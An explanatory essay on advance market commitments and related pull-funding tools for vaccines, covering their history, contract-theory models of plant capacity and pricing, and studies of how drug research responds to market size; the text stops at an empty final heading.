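# Advance market commitments and guaranteed purchases as a way to buy speed

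## Paying for a product before it exists

An advance market commitment (AMC) is a binding promise to subsidise purchases of any product that meets a set specification. The buyer makes it before the product exists, or before anyone can supply enough of it. Economists designed the AMC for vaccines against diseases of poor countries, and donors first pledged money to one in 2007. Like prizes and contracts to buy products that regulators have not yet approved, an AMC is a way to pay for results instead of effort. Governments and charities use these tools to get things invented and to get them sooner.

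The speed gained from a purchase commitment is hard to measure. A vaccine may save many lives after a buyer commits to it, but how many of those lives the commitment saved depends on what would have happened without it. The firm might have finished the vaccine on the same day anyway.

### A factory before the trial ends

In an example with invented figures, a vaccine maker's candidate is entering its last trial, which lasts two years and has a 60% chance of success. A factory costs $300 million and takes three years to build. If the firm starts building now instead of waiting for the trial result, the first doses come out in year three instead of year five, but there is a 40% chance that the factory will be useless, an expected loss of $120 million. Factories and supplies put in place before anyone knows whether the product works are called at-risk capacity.

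Whether building early is profitable depends on how much buyers will pay. Suppose the plant makes 20 million courses a year. If buyers pay $50 a course more than it costs to make, two extra years of sales bring in $2 billion, and the firm builds at once. If the margin is $1 a course, those two years bring in $40 million, or $24 million after allowing for the chance of failure. That is less than the expected loss of $120 million, so the firm waits. It may never build, because at $20 million a year the plant would take 15 years to earn back its cost.

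That leaves a gap of $96 million, which a funder can fill with push or pull funding. With push funding, such as a grant, the funder pays while the work goes on, whether or not it succeeds. Here the funder would pay $96 million today. With pull funding, the funder promises money in advance and pays only for a result that meets stated conditions. Here the funder would have to promise $160 million for an early, working vaccine, because the firm has only a 60% chance of collecting. The expected cost to the funder is the same either way.

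With a purchase commitment, the firm loses money if the trial fails, so the firm needs to know the odds. A firm that privately rates its chances at 20% would let a funder pay for the whole factory but would turn down the $160 million offer. Firms know more than funders about which projects will work, so funders are bad at picking winners. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) gives this as a main reason for pull funding. A purchase commitment doesn't cover salaries during development, and the three economists, who helped design the first AMC, want pull funding to supplement grants, not replace them.

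### Why ordinary sales give too little reason to hurry

A patent is a pull mechanism. It lets an inventor charge well above production cost for some years, if people want the product and can pay for it. Most medicines in rich countries reached the market this way, though public money funded much of the basic science.

The arrangement fails when the buyers are poor. The fullest early account of the problem is *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005), a report by a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The group estimated the whole market for vaccines in developing countries at about $500 million a year. Those countries accounted for about half of the world's doses but 5% or less of the revenue. At the time, a widely cited estimate of the cost of bringing one new medicine to approval was $802 million.

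It also fails when a few buyers can dictate the price. Health ministries, and agencies such as UNICEF that buy on their behalf, purchase most of the vaccines that poor countries use. A firm cannot recover its research spending, so once the money is spent the buyer does best by pushing the price down towards the bare cost of production. The firm expects this and invests too little, which economists call the hold-up problem. The agencies' tenders did not bind them to buy the number of doses they had asked for, so the supplier also carried the risk of weak demand. One drug executive told the Center for Global Development group, "Our worst nightmare would be to discover a vaccine for AIDS", because the company would have to give it away.

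Rich countries have similar problems. In a 2026 post on how philanthropists might spend new wealth, the Center for Global Development listed benefits that go to people who never buy the product, imitators who copy it cheaply, and political pressure on prices during a crisis. Even useful products can sell poorly, as new antibiotics do because doctors hold them in reserve to keep bacteria from becoming resistant.

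Vaccines that firms developed for rich markets typically reached developing countries 10 to 15 years later, or more. By 2002, wealthy countries had been using the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, for about 15 years, but fewer than 15% of children in the poorest countries were getting it. Price and unreliable demand, rather than scientific obstacles, explain much of this delay, and a purchase commitment can act on both price and demand.

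### Four instruments

The 2005 working group used a malaria vaccine to illustrate how an AMC would work. For each of the first 200 million treatments, the firm would receive $15, with $1 coming from the country buying the vaccine and $14 from the sponsors. The total of $3 billion was roughly what a new medicine earned in rich countries. In return, the firm would keep supplying the vaccine afterwards at a capped price of about $1 a treatment, known as the tail price. An independent committee would decide whether a vaccine met the specification, and a better vaccine that arrived later could compete for the remaining subsidy.

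Though small, the country's $1 serves as a market test, because sponsors pay only if the country also chooses to spend its own money. If a vaccine meets the full specification but no health ministry wants it, the sponsors owe nothing. The group decided against guaranteeing a quantity for the same reason.

An advance purchase agreement is a contract with one named supplier to buy a set quantity of a product that regulators have not yet approved. Because the buyer chooses the firm, it has to judge the science. It may also have to pay for doses it no longer needs by the time they arrive. Many such contracts include a deposit. If the firm keeps the deposit even when the product fails, that part of the contract is push funding, which pays for development rather than results.

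An inducement prize is a fixed sum, announced in advance, for whoever is first to meet a stated goal or meets it best. It needs no long contract. The 2005 group disliked prizes for vaccines and titled the chapter on its own scheme "A market not a prize". It objected that the winner takes everything, that nobody then has a reason to improve on the winning product, and that a prize does nothing to get doses to patients. These objections matter less when the goal is a single demonstration rather than millions of copies.

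Direct payment for at-risk capacity is the simplest of the four. The funder pays for the factory before the trial ends and loses the money if the trial fails.

| Instrument | What triggers payment | Who may claim it | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | A user buys a product that meets the specification | Any supplier whose product qualifies | Suppliers, who also carry the risk of weak demand |
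| Advance purchase agreement | The supplier delivers the agreed doses, normally after approval | One named supplier | The supplier if the product fails, apart from any deposit; the buyer if the need disappears |
| Inducement prize | A competitor meets the stated goal | Whoever is first or best | Every competitor, including those who come close and lose |
| Direct payment for at-risk capacity | The firm builds or reserves the capacity | The firm that the funder selects | The funder |

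Real deals mix these approaches. British health officials noticed a rise in meningitis C in 1994, learned from manufacturers that a vaccine was in early development, and announced in 1996 that they would buy one. Three companies responded to their 1999 tender for 18 million doses. The officials negotiated a guaranteed purchase with each, on the understanding that the first to market would get the largest share. Wyeth won approval in October 1999 and received a contract for about 10 million doses, and two slower rivals split the rest. These were advance purchase agreements with an element of a prize. The government also helped with the clinical trials and sped up its regulatory review. The Center for Global Development credits the combination of quick approval and guaranteed purchase with making the vaccine available sooner, though this case alone can't show how much of the time saved was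 due to the purchase guarantee.

A promise can also be too vague to work. The American BioShield law set aside nearly $6 billion to buy defences against biological attack, but it fixed no prices, so a firm that succeeded would still have had to negotiate the price with a single buyer. The spending authority ran out after five years, while developing a vaccine takes 7 to 20 years. Companies told the working group that the law did not go far enough.

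The names cause confusion, especially for COVID-19. Commentators often describe the American government's 2020 vaccine contracts as AMCs, but they were advance purchase agreements, because the government signed them with individual firms at differing prices. COVAX, the pooled buying scheme for COVID-19 vaccines, had a fund with "AMC" in its name, through which donors paid for doses for 92 low- and middle-income countries. The donor subsidy fits the definition of an AMC, but there was no open offer, since Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the purchasing, stated in its terms that it would select the most promising candidates itself. The terms were already blurred in 2005, when the working group's report used "advance purchase commitment" for the general idea and proposed contracts with named suppliers for vaccines close to approval.

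### From a proposal to a pledge

The economist Michael Kremer set out the scheme in two papers in 2000 under the title *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, one on the rationale and one on the design. He and Rachel Glennerster developed it in a book, *Strong Medicine* (2004). They wanted to encourage the development of vaccines that did not yet exist, above all one for malaria. Donors would top up the price of a new vaccine that met technical benchmarks, on condition that the firm set its own price close to the cost of making another dose. The subsidy would reward the research and the price condition would keep the vaccine affordable, whereas a patent rewards research by allowing the firm to charge a higher price. Kremer and Glennerster expected to concentrate the reward on a single supplier.

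Meanwhile, the Center for Global Development had set up its working group in 2003, with money from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and Kremer as one of three chairs. The group included economists, lawyers and public health specialists, and it spent much of its effort on whether a court could enforce such a promise. Its April 2005 report included draft contracts and widened the idea to cover vaccines already in late trials, where the research was mostly over.

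The Center for Global Development listed Donald Light as a member of the group in its consultation draft, but not in the final report. Light (2005) wrote in the subtitle of *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* that the report offered "poor advice to government and foundation leaders".

Governments were more receptive. By June 2005 the G7 finance ministers had agreed that such commitments were potentially a powerful mechanism, according to the Center for Global Development's *Advance Market Commitment* page. *An Advance Market Commitment for AIDS Vaccines* (2006), from the nonprofit International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, applied the scheme to HIV. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a leading cause of pneumonia in children. Candidates that covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials. The first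 money therefore went to pneumococcus, which had been added in 2005, rather than to malaria, which had prompted the idea.

Kremer and colleagues suggest that politics may favour that choice because a firm with a product near approval has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and a politician gains little from a success that arrives after leaving office.

### Two ways a promise saves time

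The choice between malaria and pneumococcus matters because a purchase commitment saves time differently for each. Economists call a product technologically distant when it still needs research, and technologically close when it is in late trials and mainly needs manufacturing capacity.

For a distant product, an advance commitment is meant to get more firms to start work, and to start sooner. The Center for Global Development estimated that the public and charitable money for malaria vaccines could carry at most one candidate through large trials to approval. If that candidate failed, a replacement would enter the expensive stage years later. A $3 billion market might draw in enough private money to test several candidates at once. The group expected small biotechnology companies to respond too, since they could license a promising discovery to a larger firm without waiting ten years or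 more for sales. This works only if firms trust the promise for a decade or longer and if more money speeds up the research. A larger market won't bring a vaccine closer if the vaccine depends on a scientific insight that testing more candidates wouldn't supply.

When a product is nearly ready, the gain in speed comes mostly from building more manufacturing capacity. Suppose 100 million people are waiting for a vaccine that has just passed its trials. A plant that makes 10 million courses a year would need ten years to reach them all, and the average person would wait five. A plant five times the size would finish in two years, and the average wait would be one year. New vaccine factories can take up to six years to set up, so a firm that chooses the small plant cannot quickly add capacity later. A better market may also persuade a firm to run trials in poor countries, apply for approval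 there earlier, or package the vaccine for clinics with few refrigerators.

The firm has less to gain from the large plant than patients do, because it sells the same 100 million courses either way and most of the large plant stands idle once the backlog is gone. In 2005 the working group expected a price subsidy to overcome this, since a supplier that vaccinates people faster also gets paid faster. Kremer and colleagues later judged that incentive too weak, because a lone supplier can claim the entire fund with a small plant, and extra capacity only brings the payments forward.

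## What contract theory says the buyer should pay for

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) presents a formal model in which a subsidy per dose gives a lone supplier little reason to build a large plant. *Management Science* published the working paper in 2022. In the model, a donor buys vaccines from a firm on behalf of a poor country. The paper compares the plants the firm would build under different kinds of promise.

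### Why the firm builds too little

The donor first announces its terms, if it has any. The firm then spends money it cannot get back, on research if the product still needs it and on a factory whose cost rises in proportion to its capacity. The firm and the donor bargain over the number of doses and the price only after the firm has spent this money, and no sale happens unless both agree.

What they bargain over is the value of the doses to the donor, minus the cost of making them. The cost of the factory does not enter, because the firm has already spent it and would rather sell at a low price than leave the plant idle. Call the firm's share of these gains β, the donor's willingness to pay for one more dose P, the cost of making a dose c, and the yearly cost of one more dose of capacity κ. One more dose a year then brings the firm β × (P − c) and costs it κ. The firm stops expanding when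 the two are equal:

P = c + κ/β

If one organisation owned the factory and also paid for the vaccines, it would expand the factory until P = c + κ. The firm stops sooner because β is less than one, so it pays for the whole plant but collects only part of what the plant is worth. This gap is the hold-up problem.

Suppose the donor will pay 10 − Q dollars for one more course when it already buys Q million courses a year. Each course costs $1 to make. Capacity to make one course a year costs $40 to build, or $2 a year at 5% interest. A firm with half the bargaining power builds until 10 − Q = 1 + 2/0.5 = 5, which gives capacity for 5 million courses a year. The efficient capacity solves 10 − Q = 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 7 million.

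With a plant that makes 5 million courses a year, the donor values the year's courses at $37.5 million. Production costs $5 million, and each side gets half of the remaining $32.5 million. The firm pays $10 million for its plant and keeps $6.25 million. With a 7-million-course plant, the amount to split rises to $38.5 million and the firm's half to $19.25 million, but the plant costs $14 million, so the firm keeps only $5.25 million. The larger plant would make the donor $3 million a year better off and the firm $1 million worse off, so the firm doesn't build it.

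The shortfall depends heavily on the firm's bargaining power. If the firm can keep only a quarter of the gains, it builds 1 million courses of capacity instead of 5 million, and at a fifth or less it builds nothing. If it could keep all the gains, it would build all 7 million.

Kremer and colleagues extend the model to several firms, each with the same bargaining power as the donor. In the example, two firms would together build capacity for 6 million courses. Kremer and colleagues find that more firms usually mean more capacity, though they construct an odd-shaped demand curve for which a third firm reduces it.

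"Efficient" here means efficient for the firm and the donor together. The donor values the country's health at less than its full worth, so the best plant for patients would be even bigger. The model has no backlog of unvaccinated people. Each year brings a new group of newborns, and capacity determines how many of them get the vaccine. In a real launch, the smaller plant would also take longer to clear the backlog.

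The result holds only if the firm cannot recover the cost of the plant and the parties settle the price after the firm has built it. A firm that could easily switch the plant to a vaccine for rich countries would be much less exposed.

### Why a subsidy per dose can add nothing

The simplest AMC puts a fund in escrow and pays the firm a fixed amount per dose until the money runs out. In this model, that does not encourage a single supplier to build a bigger plant.

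Suppose a $100 million fund earns 5% a year, keeps the interest, and pays a subsidy of $10 a course. A firm that supplies 5 million courses a year collects $50 million at the end of each of the first two years and about $8.1 million at the end of the third. A firm that supplies 7 million a year collects $70 million at the end of the first year and $36.75 million at the end of the second. Discounted at 5%, both streams are worth exactly $100 million today. The larger plant empties the fund sooner, but this doesn't make the subsidy worth more, because money left in the fund grows at the same rate as money in the firm's bank account.

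With half the bargaining power, the firm keeps half of the fund, and the donor gets the other half back through a lower negotiated price. But the firm gains the same amount however much capacity it builds, so it still builds 5 million and the donor's money adds no capacity.

This result depends on the fund earning interest at the firm's discount rate. A firm that is short of cash, or that doubts the donor will still pay in year three, would prefer to be paid early and would have some reason to build more. The result also depends on the subsidy being temporary. If the donor endowed a permanent subsidy, supplying more this year would not reduce the money available in later years, and every extra dose would earn the firm more.

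It is less clear whether competition between suppliers makes the plain subsidy effective. Kremer and colleagues write in their introduction that the subsidy does little for capacity "without intense supplier competition", which suggests that it works when firms compete hard. But in their model the subsidy adds no capacity however many firms compete, because of how they model bargaining. Each firm's reward depends on what it adds to a group of sellers, and a group that already has one seller would use up the fund without any help. If firms instead raced to claim a common fund, a firm with a bigger plant would take a bigger share, so the subsidy would encourage building. Real suppliers may behave more like this than like members of a bargaining group.

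One fix is to let the fund lose real value over time. Suppose the $100 million earns the firm no interest before it is paid out. A firm that supplies 5 million courses a year now collects $50 million twice, worth $93.0 million today, while a firm that supplies 7 million collects $70 million and then $30 million, worth $93.9 million. The reward for speed is less than $1 million, which the firm has to share with the donor, and the extra capacity would cost $80 million to build. In the model, the incentive grows as the fund is made larger and lasts longer, until it equals the incentive from a permanent subsidy.

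The effect disappears if the interest goes back to the donor, because each dollar paid to the firm costs the donor a dollar that would have kept earning interest. Kremer and colleagues suggest selling the right to the interest to a bank that takes no part in the bargaining.

### Paying for committed supply or for the plant itself

A supply commitment raises what a firm earns from building a larger plant. The firm promises a yearly quantity, and the donor gives it a matching share of the fund. If the target is 10 million courses a year, a firm that commits to 5 million can draw $50 million of a $100 million fund, and one that commits to 7 million can draw $70 million. The extra 2 million courses bring in $20 million in subsidy, whereas they would bring in none under the plain design. This incentive is as strong as that of a permanent subsidy, but the donor doesn't have to promise to pay forever.

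A supply commitment is not always worth offering, though. The donor pays the same amount for every course of capacity, including those the firm would have built anyway. When the firm has half the bargaining power, it builds 5 million courses without a subsidy. Raising that to 7 million would require a subsidy worth $2 a course on all 7 million, which would leave the donor worse off than doing nothing. In this example, a supply commitment benefits the donor only if the firm's share of the gains is below about 47%. Kremer and colleagues prove that such a cut-off exists in general, as long as the donor's gain has a single peak. So the donor that would otherwise drive the hardest bargain gains most from committing.

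A contract that fixes capacity does better. The donor pays only if the firm installs a stated capacity or supplies the quantity that such a plant would produce. Because the payment doesn't rise with each course, the donor can set it just high enough to get the firm to build the full-sized plant. With equal bargaining power, the firm loses $1 million a year by building capacity for 7 million courses instead of 5 million. A fund worth $2 million a year covers this loss, since the firm keeps half and the rest returns to the donor through the price.

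| Arrangement | Capacity if the firm keeps 25% of the gains | Donor's net gain a year | Capacity if the firm keeps 50% | Donor's net gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 1 million courses | $6.4 million | 5 million courses | $16.3 million |
| Subsidy per dose, from a fund that keeps its interest | 1 million | Less than $6.4 million | 5 million | Less than $16.3 million |
| Supply commitment, best terms for the donor | 5.6 million | $19.6 million | Not worth offering | No change |
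| Contract for a fixed capacity | 7 million | $24.4 million | 7 million | $18.3 million |

In the 25% case, the supply commitment needs a fund worth about $26 million a year, while the capacity contract needs $18 million and results in a bigger plant.

Paying for capacity also requires more of the donor. It has to know the firm's costs to determine the efficient plant size, and it has to check that the plant exists and works. Kremer and colleagues warn that the firm might collect the payment and then sell the factory for another use, or "build a shabby one and abandon it". Paying on delivered quantity avoids this, but then the firm has to trust the donor until the doses are ready.

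A guaranteed purchase can also get the firm to build the same capacity. Suppose the donor gives the firm the right to sell it up to 7 million courses a year, forever, at slightly more than $3 each. That price covers the cost of production and the plant, and there is nothing left to bargain over, so the firm builds capacity for all 7 million. But the donor would have to set aside about $420 million at 5% interest, and budget rules rarely let governments promise money indefinitely. If the guarantee expires after a few years, the firm has to bargain again over all later sales.

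The tail price also helps with hold-up. In the model, a firm without a price cap gains by keeping doses scarce, because each dose is then worth more to the donor and sells at a higher price. A $3 cap removes that gain. The firm could still refuse to supply at the capped price until the donor agreed to raise it, so the contract also needs a supply obligation.

Kremer and colleagues also find that having separate organisations fund the subsidy and bargain with the firm helps, as when Gavi bought pneumococcal vaccine with money from governments and the Gates Foundation. The firm has less to gain from scarcity when the negotiator cares less about the vaccine. This result follows from their bargaining assumptions, and a negotiator that cares too little might put less effort into getting doses to children.

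None of these designs is best in every setting. *Vaccine Procurement Contracts for Developing Countries* (Martin, Gupta and Natarajan, 2020) compared a per-dose subsidy, like one a global health organisation had recently used, with two other contracts under the same fixed budget. The best contract depended on the budget's size, and the organisation could get more capacity for the same money by choosing the contract that suited its budget.

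Kremer and colleagues assume that the donor knows how much vaccine it will want each year. *Providing Certainty* (2026) applies a general model of commitment to a government that offers an AMC while unsure of its future demand.

### When only the firm knows its costs

So far we have assumed that the donor knows what a dose costs to make. But the economists who advised on the pneumococcal commitment interviewed companies and consultants and still found it hard to narrow the range of plausible costs.

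Suppose the cost per course is either $1 or $3, with equal odds, and only the firm knows which. The firm keeps a quarter of the bargaining gains. If the donor knew the cost, it would order 7 million courses of capacity from a low-cost firm and 5 million from a high-cost one. Because the donor doesn't know, a low-cost firm can claim to be high-cost and get the more generous terms. To make this less tempting, the donor should cut the high-cost order to 4.5 million. Even then, a low-cost firm earns $2.25 million a year, compared with about $0.1 million with no deal.

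The donor therefore has to choose between overpaying when costs turn out to be low and getting too little vaccine when they are high. Overpayment is politically awkward because critics who learn the true cost afterwards can call the profit a giveaway. Kremer and colleagues point out that a donor that tries to avoid this criticism altogether will order too little when vaccine is expensive to make. The conflict goes away if the firm has a lot of bargaining power, because a low-cost firm then does so well without a deal that it has little to gain from overstating its costs.

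A binding promise doesn't remove this problem. *Contracting for Information* (2026) studies a buyer that commits to a contract before a researcher invests and learns its own costs, so the buyer can't hold up the researcher by changing the terms later. The researcher still invests too little, because it has to share the returns with the buyer. The terms of an advance commitment may therefore still give the firm too little.

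### Products that still need research

For a technologically distant product, the firm must also decide whether to do the research at all. The plain subsidy per dose helps with this decision, although it does not help with the size of the plant.

In the example with equal bargaining power, the firm earns $6.25 million a year once a vaccine exists. Suppose the research costs the equivalent of $10 million a year, or $200 million up front at 5%. Without a commitment, the firm would lose money, so it doesn't start. A fund worth $7.5 million a year gives the firm an extra $3.75 million, just enough to cover the research. The donor gains $12.5 million a year from a vaccine that would not otherwise exist. The fund doesn't affect the size of the plant, which the firm still builds for 5 million rather than 7 million.

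A research commitment mainly has to be large enough, while a capacity commitment has to be designed so that firms earn more by building more capacity. This is why Kremer and colleagues think the original AMC design suited a malaria vaccine better than a pneumococcal one. However, their model treats research as a single payment that always succeeds, with no rival teams or date of discovery. It therefore shows whether a commitment leads to a vaccine, but not how many years sooner the vaccine arrives.

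Quality is harder to secure. When a product is close to market, the donor can see the candidates and write the specification around them. When a vaccine is ten years away, nobody can list everything that would make it worth having, and a firm may find a cheap way to meet the contract's terms with a nearly useless product. The donor could keep the right to reject such a product, but if it reads the specification too strictly, firms face a new form of hold-up.

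The donor may also fail to reject a useless product even when it can. Its money sits in escrow and can't be spent on anything else. Both sides gain if the donor approves a bad vaccine, because the fund pays out and they can split the money, with the donor's share coming back through side terms or a lower price elsewhere. The firm expects this, so a larger fund does not encourage research at all. In the example, a useless product earns the firm half the fund. A useful one earns it half the fund plus $5.25 million a year from a plant for 7 million, less $10 million for research. The firm gets half the fund either way, so the fund doesn't affect its choice, and it makes the useless product.

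The market test prevents this, because a health ministry that has to pay even a tiny amount itself will refuse a useless vaccine. A useless product then earns the firm nothing, so the whole fund adds to the firm's incentive to do real research. A fund worth $9.5 million a year would be enough to get both the research and the full-sized plant.

The test works only if the country can tell a good vaccine from a bad one and spends its own money. It fails if the donor or the firm quietly reimburses the country. Even when the country does spend its own money, if the payment is too high, a poor country will turn down a good vaccine and the arrangement will collapse. If the country takes part in the bargaining, it can also threaten to block the large subsidy by withholding its small payment, and so claim part of the money meant for the firm. Kremer and colleagues treat the test as secondary for a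 product close to completion, because the donor can already judge its quality. Critics have also objected that a country might choose a less effective vaccine because its people find it more acceptable, and the sponsors would pay for it.

One advantage to the donor of signing before the research begins is that the firm doesn't yet know its production costs either, so it can't exploit private knowledge of them. In the example with costs of $1 or $3, this saves the donor about $1.1 million a year. That saving would make a distant vaccine the better purchase if its research cost less than about $24 million up front. Few vaccines are that cheap to develop, so the saving normally offsets only a small part of the extra subsidy.

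The buyer can also reward research through the production contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) considers a buyer that cannot observe the inventor's effort or each firm's production costs. The buyer does best mainly by favouring the inventor for the production contract when the invention is valuable enough and disadvantaging the inventor when it isn't. A cash prize only supplements this. An AMC is similar because it rewards the inventor through sales, and the reward grows with demand for the product.

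### When paying only for success costs more

In the factory example that opened the discussion of pull funding, a grant and a promised payment had the same expected cost because the funder knew the firm's odds. If the funder doesn't know the odds, pull funding can cost much more.

Suppose two firms each need $100 million to develop a product. One has a 20% chance of success and the other a 50% chance, and each firm's chance is private information. The funder wants both to try and will pay the same reward for each success. To attract the weaker firm, the reward has to be $500 million, since 20% of that is $100 million. The stronger firm would have accepted a reward of $200 million but collects $500 million if it succeeds. The expected cost is $100 million for the weaker firm plus $250 million for the stronger one, or $350 million. Grants to both firms would cost $200 million.

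The $150 million difference goes to the stronger firm as profit. The firm earns it only if the funder can't see the odds, has to offer every firm the same reward, and wants the weaker firm to take part. If the funder wants only the stronger firm, it can offer a $200 million reward, which has an expected cost of $100 million. Adding the weaker firm increases the expected cost by $250 million and, if the two efforts are independent, raises the chance of at least one success only from 50% to 60%. A $100 million grant to the weaker firm would add the same ten percentage points.

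Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, give a similar example for COVID-19 vaccines, with two firms whose chances of success are 20% and 5%. If a unit of capacity costs $4, the stronger firm needs a price of $20 a dose and the weaker one needs $80. They also assume that a firm takes part only if its expected income is at least 1.5 times its expected cost. For the two firms in the earlier example, that would raise the reward to $750 million and the buyer's expected cost to $525 million. A government that knows each firm's chances could avoid much of this cost by signing a separate contract with each, and it is more likely to know them late in the trials.

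The comparison so far has understated the case for pull funding by leaving out firms that have almost no chance of success but would still ask for a grant. Suppose two such firms apply, each knowing that its odds are 1%, and the funder can't tell them from the others. Four grants cost $400 million, which is more than the prize. The same two firms would ignore a $500 million prize, because each would have to spend $100 million for expected winnings of $5 million. Ahuja and colleagues also argue that a firm that bears its own costs has a reason to keep them down and to stop when a project becomes hopeless.

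Combining a grant with a prize can get most of the advantages of both. Suppose the funder covers $85 million of each firm's costs and pays $75 million for each success. The 20% firm expects $100 million and breaks even. The 50% firm expects $122.5 million. A 1% firm would expect $85.75 million for spending $100 million, so it would not apply. The expected cost is $222.5 million, only slightly more than grants to the two serious firms and much less than a pure prize. The funder still has to audit costs, because a hopeless firm would apply if it could claim the $85 million and spend only $80 million.

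Ahuja and colleagues recommended roughly this split in mid-2020, with push funding for 85% of costs and an AMC open to all suppliers for courses delivered early. The required price was still about $69 a course, for a product they assumed cost $1 to make, because it was determined by the weakest candidate in their recommended worldwide portfolio, which had a 13% chance of success. Raising the grant share for the weakest candidates, or leaving some of them out, would have lowered the price.

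A grant can be better than a prize even when the funder can't see how hard a firm works, although that is the usual argument for prizes. Rietzke and Chen (2020), in *Push or pull?*, model a funder who can't observe effort and also knows less than the firm about the project's prospects. An earlier working paper with the same main title shows that the two problems together can make a grant the best way to pay. Each problem limits how well the funder can solve the other. For example, a prize large enough to motivate effort also overpays firms that were likely to succeed anyway.

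## Whether larger expected sales draw more research

The case for purchase commitments depends on firms doing more research when they expect to earn more from it. Economists have tested this on medicines and vaccines. They usually report the result as an elasticity, the percentage by which research or new products increase when the market grows by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, a market 10% larger brings 5% more new drugs.

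Comparing research in large and small markets can mislead, because a good drug creates its own market. To find out whether larger expected sales lead to more research, economists need a change in market size that has nothing to do with the science. The choice of measure also matters, because more trials do not always lead to more approved products, and neither count shows whether a product arrived sooner.

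### An ageing population

As the American baby boom generation grew older, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew, regardless of what chemists were discovering. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held those spending patterns fixed and let only the age groups' incomes change between 1970 and 2000. They called the result the potential market and compared it with the number of drugs that American regulators approved.

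When a drug category's potential market grew by 1% relative to other categories, approvals of new non-generic drugs in that category rose by about 4%, and approvals of drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States rose by about 3.5%.

These responses look implausibly large, but actual markets changed more than potential ones. In a survey of doctors, drug use rose by about 4% for every 1% increase in the potential market. New drugs therefore increased roughly in proportion to actual use, an elasticity of about 1. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

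The main weakness is that a population ages slowly, so it is hard to separate the effect of ageing from other gradual changes, such as scientific progress in one field. Controlling for public research funding or deaths from each disease made little difference. But when Acemoglu and Linn allowed each of 16 broad drug classes its own time trend, the estimate for non-generic drugs became too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The estimate also lost statistical significance when they left out antibiotics.

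The comparison also shows only how firms divide their research between categories, not whether a larger total market leads to more research overall. Without the controls for changes common to all categories, the elasticity fell to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new active ingredients, though other changes over those decades may explain part of the drop. A commitment for one disease might therefore draw some of its research away from other diseases.

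### Vaccine policies and clinical trials

Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress protected manufacturers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits by setting up a fund to compensate people injured by them. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. The policies were meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that new technology had prompted the policies.

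She compared new clinical trials for the six affected vaccine groups with trials for 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. Before the policies, firms started about one trial every two years for each affected disease. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year. The result was similar when she restricted the comparison to diseases that more closely resembled the affected ones.

The hepatitis B recommendation raised expected vaccine revenue by about $518 million a year, and the Medicare change raised it by $98 million. Each new trial represented about $16 million of expected development spending. Finkelstein calculated from these figures that firms spent 6 cents more a year on research and development for each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue.

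Trials increased about a year after each policy took effect. Approvals rose only after a policy had been in place for seven years, by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each affected disease. This delay matches the usual seven to eight years between the start of a vaccine trial and approval.

Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patent filings, although her data on both were poor. She concluded that firms already had products that had not been worth testing at the old level of demand. Established vaccine makers, the firms most likely to have such products, accounted for almost all of the increase in clinical trials in the first three years. This supports commitments for technologically close products more strongly than for products that still need basic research, though Finkelstein left open whether larger or differently designed rewards would have more effect on the latter.

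Finkelstein judged that the new hepatitis B trials merely let firms take sales from one another, since the existing vaccine was already about 95% effective. Flu vaccines had more room for improvement, since the best one was only 58% effective. In 2003 regulators approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978, which was 85% effective in healthy adults. Finkelstein credited the 1993 policy with this vaccine, but she did so by projecting her estimates beyond the years she had studied. In valuing the improvement at $4.3 billion a year or more, she also assumed that regulators would approve the spray for older people, which they had not yet done.

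Her evidence comes from only three policies, and every affected disease already had a vaccine. The response might be quite different for a disease that has none.

### Why the estimates differ

Later studies found smaller responses. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated that a 1% larger market leads to about 0.23% more new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient. They measured the market as the amount patients, insurers and governments would spend on a class of diseases during a drug's patent life. Counting new chemical entities gives a breakthrough the same weight as a new molecule that works no better than an old one.

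Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, compared research on the world's deadliest diseases. They found that a disease with four times the market of another attracted only about twice the research, an elasticity of about 0.5. Because they compared different diseases, some of the difference in research may reflect how hard each disease is to treat.

A study of Medicare Part D, which added outpatient prescription drugs to the programme, found a much larger response. Healthcare Economist, a blog, quotes its estimate that the elasticity of approvals was about 2.8. Drug trials also increased most in the classes that Medicare patients use most.

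| Study | How it measures the market | What it counts | Increase for a 1% larger market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Potential demand as Americans aged | Approved non-generic drugs | About 4% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, adjusted for actual use | Number of drugs that doctors' patients used | Approved non-generic drugs | About 1% |
| Medicare Part D study quoted by Healthcare Economist | Larger market from new insurance coverage | Approved drugs | About 2.8% |
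| Agarwal and Gaule | Differences between diseases | Clinical trials | About 0.5% |
| Dubois and colleagues | Expected spending during the patent life | New chemical entities | 0.23% |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from how each study measures the market. A small change in the number of older patients can accompany a much larger change in sales, so an elasticity based on potential demand will be higher than one based on spending. Studies that compare drug classes also count research that firms move between classes.

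Diminishing returns may explain why some elasticities are below 1. Firms pursue the most promising ideas first, so each extra dollar produces less. Dubois and colleagues also suggest that approval has become more expensive and that the industry has already made many of the easier discoveries.

The lower estimates are a better guide for a donor because a commitment adds actual revenue, which is closer to what Dubois and colleagues measured than to the potential demand in the baby-boom study.

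### What $1 billion might buy

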